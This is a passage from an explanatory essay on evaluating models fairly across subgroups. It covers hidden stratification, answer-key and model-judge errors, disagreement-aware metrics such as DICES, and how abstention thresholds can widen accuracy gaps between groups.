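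A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without, who were untreated and whose lives were in the most danger. It had apparently learned to detect the drain, which was present in 80% of the cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the important subgroups before testing, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also look for a pattern in the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but a rare group may produce too few errors to notice. Finally, software can cluster examples by the model's internal representation of them, and people can then examine the clusters with the most errors.

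Clustering had mixed results. In the chest X-rays, 17% of images in the cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors, so a person comparing the two could have spotted the problem. But in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

A developer could try the same search on an assistant's wrong answers, and might find a cluster of prompts in a dialect that nobody had labeled. But clusters can change between runs, so *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages results over several runs. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) uses clusters in training, treating them as estimated subgroups and training a new model to do as well as possible on the subgroup where it performs worst.

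### When the answer key is at fault

The reliability of subgroup scores depends on which answers the test counts as correct. If the reference response is "diaper" and the model writes "nappy", an exact-match test marks a good British answer wrong. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that exact-match scoring is especially unreliable for languages with many word forms or no standard spelling. The model then appears to fail speakers of those languages even when its answers are good.

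Translation can also introduce errors into a test's answer key. For *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), reviewers checked 144 items from MMMLU, a translated version of the general knowledge test MMLU. They found major defects in 38, including 23 whose answer options no longer matched the originals. On another set of questions, the reviewers and an automatic scorer marked the same share of answers correct in English and in Korean, but their shares differed by 11.3 percentage points in Chinese and 14 in Hindi. Errors of that size could create a false gap between languages or hide a real one.

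#### Models as judges

Many developers have another model judge the answers, which avoids exact matching but can introduce a preference for one language or style. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to pick the correct one of two answers in 15 languages. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than guessing. The study used MMMLU, so faulty translations may explain part of this gap. When the question was in English and the two answers were in different languages, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was right.

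One possible explanation is that judges prefer text they find predictable. Zhou and colleagues found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between how surprising an answer was and how strongly the judge preferred it. The judge they examined in detail still favoured English over Chinese even when the answers were equally predictable.

Model judges can also pick a clear winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref comparisons on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When people disagreed over whether to comply with a request, the judge chose the compliant response in 68% of cases, the refusal in 18%, and a tie in the rest. It also preferred refusals that recommended professional help to those that did not. When prompts were unclear, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that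 covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests. This stops the judge from penalising a legitimate style, but it also removes the questions on which minority views are most likely to differ. A developer could instead keep those prompts in a separate test and score them against the whole range of human answers.

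### Scoring against a distribution of human answers

Suppose that 70% of people call a chat message harmless, 20% call it rude and 10% call it threatening. An ordinary test would count only "harmless" as correct. The table compares three models by how much of each model's probability would have to move between labels to match people's answers. This amount is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and people's shares.

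| | Harmless | Rude | Threatening | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Model B | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Model C | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.10 |

For Model C, the calculation is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. All three models would be right on the ordinary test, but the distance shows that Model A doesn't reflect the disagreement. The distance is the same for B and C, although B gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately whether a model has dropped any credible minority answer.

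Cross-entropy would penalise Model B infinitely for that zero, and even a perfect match would not score 0. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for models that learn from disagreement. The competition used cross-entropy in earlier years but switched to distances after Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that cross-entropy could behave counterintuitively.

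For ratings on a scale, the organisers used a distance that also counts how far each predicted rating has to move to match the ratings people gave. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and someone replies "hi". On a sarcasm scale from 1 to 6, four people rated the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 1 every time is off by an average of 0.75 points, while one that predicts 6 is off by 4.25.

With only four ratings, the human distribution is a rough estimate, since one more person could change it considerably. In the competition's second task, models predicted each labeler's answer separately. This can expose a model that gets the overall proportions right but assigns the views to the wrong people.

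#### DICES

Few datasets have enough ratings per item to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built one for judgements of safety, which they describe in *DICES Dataset*. It contains conversations in which people were trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 labelers in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The larger part has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from labelers in the United States and India.

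For the smaller part, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of labelers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They removed 19 labelers for poor work, which left 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial labelers. Everyone judged the same conversations, so differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse material.

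Each conversation also has a label from a safety expert, which other experts checked. This label differed from the labelers' majority vote on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. A model could therefore look much too cautious or much too permissive, depending on which labels the developer tested it against.

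A developer could use DICES to compare a safety filter's predictions with the judgements of each group. But if half of the 23 Black labelers called a conversation unsafe, the 95% interval for that share would be about ±20 points. Averaging over 350 conversations reduces some of the noise, but the same 23 people judged them all. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

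Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used DICES to estimate how many ratings a test needs. They simulated one model that answered like the labelers and another with 30% of its answers changed at random, then checked when a test could reliably tell them apart. Comparing the models' average distances from the distribution of human answers took 1,000 ratings, with 100 people judging each of 10 conversations. Comparing their accuracy against the most common label took 5,000 ratings, with 40 people judging each conversation. Tests usually collect three to five ratings per item.

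A labeler's habits affect every item they judge, and ignoring this made the results look more certain than they were. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found, across seven datasets, that a fixed budget can be better spent on fewer items with more ratings each. But Pandita and colleagues found that some measures needed only one rating per item on a dataset of toxic comments. Ten conversations also can't represent everything users ask, however many people judge them.

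### Coarse labels, privacy and false alarms

Critics of subgroup evaluation object that its categories are too coarse. "Asian" includes people with little in common, and "Indian English" covers many varieties. Aroyo and colleagues say they kept their categories broad to make recruitment and analysis manageable, and expect finer ones to reveal more. Testing broad categories can still reveal a large gap, which the developer can then investigate by dividing the group further. But a good score for a whole category doesn't rule out a failure for some of its members, so searching for unnamed groups is also useful.

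Privacy is a more serious concern, because recording people's race, age or religion can expose them to harm. The DICES labelers consented, supplied their own details and could choose "prefer not to answer" for any question. Developers can avoid much of the problem by recording the dialect of a test question instead of the identity of a user. Matched pairs require speakers of the dialect to write or check the questions, but they don't require personal information about the people who later use the assistant. Studying what different groups consider offensive still requires personal details about the people answering, and those who decline to give them may differ from those who agree.

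Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 groups that the model serves equally well, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The same problem arises in *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests how well models direct customers' messages to the right department in 12 languages. A second model checked the answer key and disputed 9 of 322 labels, 4 of them in Spanish. If disputes fell on the languages at random, Spanish would receive at least four only about 0.4% of the time, but at least one of the 12 languages would receive that many about 5% of the time. With only about 27 items per language, *PolyRoute* draws no conclusions about label quality in individual languages.

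Naming a few main comparisons in advance reduces false alarms. For a longer list, developers can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each group, they calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, then rank these probabilities from smallest to largest. With 20 groups and a 5% limit, they compare the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. They then flag every group up to the last one that falls below its threshold. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged gaps should be false alarms.

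Stricter thresholds also make real failures easier to miss, especially in small groups. A developer who sees a suspicious result can collect more data, for example by writing 200 new questions for that group. A large, real gap should appear again in the new data, while one caused by chance usually won't.

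## When should a model abstain, and who bears the cost?

If tests show that a model is unreliable on some questions, its developer can have it abstain, which means declining to answer all or part of a question. This prevents some wrong answers but also leaves some people without an answer, and either effect may be larger for some groups than for others.

A model can have three different reasons to hold back, and each calls for a different response:

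- The model doesn't know. Asked when a village school opened, it may never have learned the date. It should decline, because nothing the user could add would help.
- The question lacks necessary information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the vet has prescribed a dose per kilogram. The model should ask what the dog weighs, since the rest is multiplication.
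- Informed people disagree. No further detail would settle whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and "I don't know" wrongly suggests that the model is missing a fact. It should set out the main positions, as Overton pluralism recommends.

Withholding a direct answer can be worse than giving one. If a model presents "both sides" of whether antibiotics cure colds, it makes a settled question look open. If it asks for clarification when the meaning is obvious, it wastes the user's time.

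Abstention can also be partial. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, refrain from acting when they should. An agent can refuse one problematic step and still complete the safe ones. At first, the model used to judge the agents' responses did not classify this as abstention, so the researchers had to change its instructions.

### Answering only above a threshold

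The standard method is selective prediction, in which a model answers only if its confidence score, such as the probability of its most likely label, reaches a threshold. Researchers report the accuracy of the answers given and the share of questions answered, which they call "coverage". This is unrelated to the coverage of a dataset.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with varying confidence:

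| Threshold | Questions answered | Right answers | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |
| 70% | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| 90% | 500 | 480 | 96% |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% avoids 60 wrong answers but loses 240 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and declining is worth 0, the model should answer when its probability p of being right satisfies

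p > c/(1 + c).

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 90% if the mistake does nine times as much harm.

A low confidence score doesn't show why the model is uncertain. A classifier that gives "hateful" and "not hateful" 50% each may have failed to interpret the post, or it may have learned that people split evenly over similar posts. The developer would want to handle these two cases differently.

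### Using disagreement to decide

In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) use labelers' disagreement to decide when a classifier should abstain. They first tried soft labels, hoping that a model trained on them would be less confident about disputed posts. The hate speech data had only one to five labels per post, and the model often remained confident about disputed posts. With thresholds set to reach 95% accuracy, the soft-label model could classify only 32% of posts, compared with 48% for a model trained on majority labels.

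They therefore kept the model trained on majority labels and added a second model to estimate how a crowd would divide. The system measures the distance between the two models' probabilities. It can also add the first model's entropy, which is high when that model is unsure. If the total is too high, the system abstains. The table shows three cases. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two predictions match, and the entropy uses natural logarithms.

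| Estimated crowd | Classifier | Distance | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 5% | 95% to 5% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% to 50% | 95% to 5% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 50% to 50% | 50% to 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With a limit of 0.5, the system answers only in the first case. Without the entropy term, it would also answer in the third, where the classifier matches the crowd perfectly but both are evenly divided.

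*Crowd-Calibrator* worked well for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task for which Khurana and colleagues had 100 labels per item. At 90% accuracy, the model could answer 36% of the 312 test items with *Crowd-Calibrator*, compared with 8% with an ordinary confidence threshold.

For hate speech, no dataset had enough labels per post, so *Crowd-Calibrator* imitated a crowd by training a small classifier on the labels from each of 24 prolific labelers. This worked no better than an ordinary threshold, as both methods answered about 70% of posts at 90% accuracy. The method did better on three other hate speech collections, but the paper reports results for whichever set of labelers worked best on each, which favours its method.

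All these accuracy figures count the majority label as correct. The crowd estimate could still be useful to people who hold minority views if the developer displayed it. A moderator would learn more from an estimate that about half of people would probably find a post hateful than from an abstention alone.

### Model judges that abstain

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let a model judge abstain when comparing two responses. They prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different labeler's choices, and use the agreement between its verdicts as a measure of confidence. A cheap model judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

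The developer chooses how often the verdicts should agree with people, for example 85% of the time. The method then checks thresholds on a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. It picks the lowest threshold at which even a pessimistic estimate of the disagreement rate stays below 15%. In 1,000 trials on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the method met the 85% target 91% of the time and judged 63% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it had to judge them all.

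Jung and colleagues also collected three to five human judgements per pair to see whether the system abstained where people disagree. On average, 90.2% of labelers sided with the majority on pairs that the system judged, and 81.5% on pairs where it abstained. This difference is more substantial than it looks, because labelers who chose at random in panels of this size would produce an average majority of between 69% and 75%, so the second figure isn't far above chance. Labelers still agreed unanimously on many of the pairs where the system abstained.

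The guarantee covers only agreement with the majority. If 55% of people prefer one response, a judge that picks it counts as fully correct. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that when human raters disagree, comparing judges with a single pooled label often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people. When the researchers compared judges and people on equal terms, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

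Several methods build on this approach. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among the verdicts a judge gives. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses several judges, because a single judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain items in a second way before abstaining, so the system can judge more of them, but it leaves subjective questions to future work. These methods make the guarantee more useful, but it still protects the same people's judgement.

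### How SFT teaches a model to answer

If every reference response in an SFT dataset answers the question, each training step makes answering more likely and "I don't know" less likely. The model learns to give a confident date for the village school whether or not it learned the date in pretraining. Rules for labelers can have the same effect. InstructGPT's labelers had to skip very unclear prompts, so few of its examples could show the model how to ask what a user means.

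Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence of this in Tulu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. SFT made the model better at abstaining on most kinds of unanswerable question but much worse when the context lacked a necessary detail. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such prompts, though they did not test this by adding more.

Adding refusals to the data can make a model decline too often. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 history questions, and the reference response is "I don't know" for the 200 that its labelers couldn't answer. Nothing in a question shows whether the labeler knew the answer. A model that can't find a pattern will learn to decline about 20% of history questions, including some it could have answered. A model that does find a pattern may find a false one and learn, for example, to decline questions about Africa.

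A developer can reduce this risk by basing refusals on what the model knows instead of what the labeler knows. For example, the developer can ask the model each question several times before SFT and write "I don't know" as the target answer only for questions it usually gets wrong. For missing information, the developer can pair each complete problem with a copy that lacks the context needed to solve it. Kirichenko and colleagues made such copies from mathematics and science problems for part of their test. Training on both versions would encourage the model to check for the missing detail, since the final question is the same in each.

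#### AbstentionBench

The full test draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They include questions with no known answer, a false premise, missing context or unclear intent, as well as subjective questions and questions about recent events. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should have.

Abstention results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical test with missing patient details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Some gave definite answers even though their reasoning included doubts.

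Unnecessary abstention was a smaller problem. When models abstained, they were usually right to, although the test largely leaves out refusals for safety or policy reasons. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The model that judged whether each response was an abstention was right only 88% of the time. It also accepted any suitable form of abstention, so a model that replied "I can't answer that" to the dog owner would pass, although asking for the dog's weight would be far more useful.

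### How often do current models guess?

More recent figures exist for factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

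The researchers call this the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at its release that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

Leading models now know much more, but their guessing rates vary widely. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revised test from October, lists the lowest rates as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

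Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and leaves about 9% without a full answer. This implies a guessing rate of a little over half, which is consistent with the scoring rule. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so a model maximises its net score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

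A low guessing rate isn't enough to make a model useful. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. If such a model knew 10% of the answers, it would be wrong on about 7% of all questions and leave 83% without a full answer. Artificial Analysis also reports results by subject, but these can't show whether a model guesses more often when the user writes in a dialect.

### When abstention widens the gap between groups

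Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions from each of two groups and abstains on the 100 it is least confident about in each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before abstaining | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answers avoided | 80 | 30 |
| Right answers lost | 20 | 70 |
| Accuracy on the other 900 questions | 97.8% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 83.9%, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 27.8. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy may think that abstention is working. In the second group, the model would have answered 30% of the declined questions incorrectly, the same share as if it had chosen which questions to decline at random. This could happen if the model confidently misreads the second group's dialect.

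In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found effects of this kind in five datasets of images and text. They chose tasks on which models rely on misleading clues, such as negation words when judging how two sentences are related. On that task, when the model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On a task about hair colour in photos, abstention lowered accuracy in the worst group.

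The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the two-group example, this would give accuracies of 92.1% and 75.2%, so the second group would gain about five points instead of none. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group than their hypothetical counterparts.

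#### Why confidence can mislead

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define an answer's margin as the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model gives right answers where the margin is at least τ, gives wrong ones where it is −τ or lower, and abstains in between. If F(τ) is the share of margins below τ, the accuracy is

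A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

They prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, abstaining more raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below. The table applies the formula to bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy with abstaining | Questions answered |
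|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.4% | 82% |
| 70% | 76.9% | 66% |
| 40% | 35.9% | 63% |

In the last group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so removing the uncertain ones leaves a larger share of wrong answers. Under the formula, the gap between groups can also shrink. Here the gap between the first two groups falls from 20 points to 18.5, but the model declines 34% of the second group's questions and only 18% of the first's.

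Jones and colleagues propose reducing the difference in accuracy between groups before adding abstention. They trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group at a more similar rate, though small gaps remained on two datasets. This method requires group labels during training. If a developer has none, estimating groups by clustering, as *No Subclass Left Behind* does, might work, provided that the clusters correspond to the groups that abstention harms.

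These were image and text classifiers, tested on tasks chosen because models were known to fail on them. The results show that abstention can widen gaps, but not how often it does so in chat assistants.

### When a model declines one group more often

A developer could also try to equalise accuracy by setting a stricter threshold for the group with more errors. In the bell-curve example, raising the second group's accuracy from 70% to 90% would require the model to decline about 86% of that group's questions. The group would get fewer wrong answers, but very few answers overall.

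A model can also refuse some groups more often without anyone intending it. Yang found that base models give African American English lower probabilities than standard English. An assistant that uses such probabilities to measure its confidence may decline a dialect speaker's question that it would have answered correctly. Refusals in SFT data could have a similar effect if they contain words that one group uses harmlessly, because the model may learn to refuse prompts that contain those words.

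Accuracy on answered questions would not reveal this problem. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions in standard English and 80% in a dialect, and 95% of its answers in each are correct. For every 1,000 questions each group asks, standard English speakers get about 903 right answers and dialect speakers get 760. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of such differences to future work.

The harm from an unanswered question also depends on what the user can do next. Khurana and colleagues note that selective prediction assumes something more accurate is available when the model abstains. A hospital can send an uncertain X-ray to a radiologist, but a Chichewa speaker using a health advice line at night may have nobody else to ask. The same refusal rate can therefore harm some groups more than others.

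Developers should report three figures for each group: the share of questions answered, the accuracy on those questions, and the share of all questions answered correctly. For small groups, they should include a confidence interval for each figure. Pairs of questions that differ only in dialect can show whether dialect itself causes refusals.
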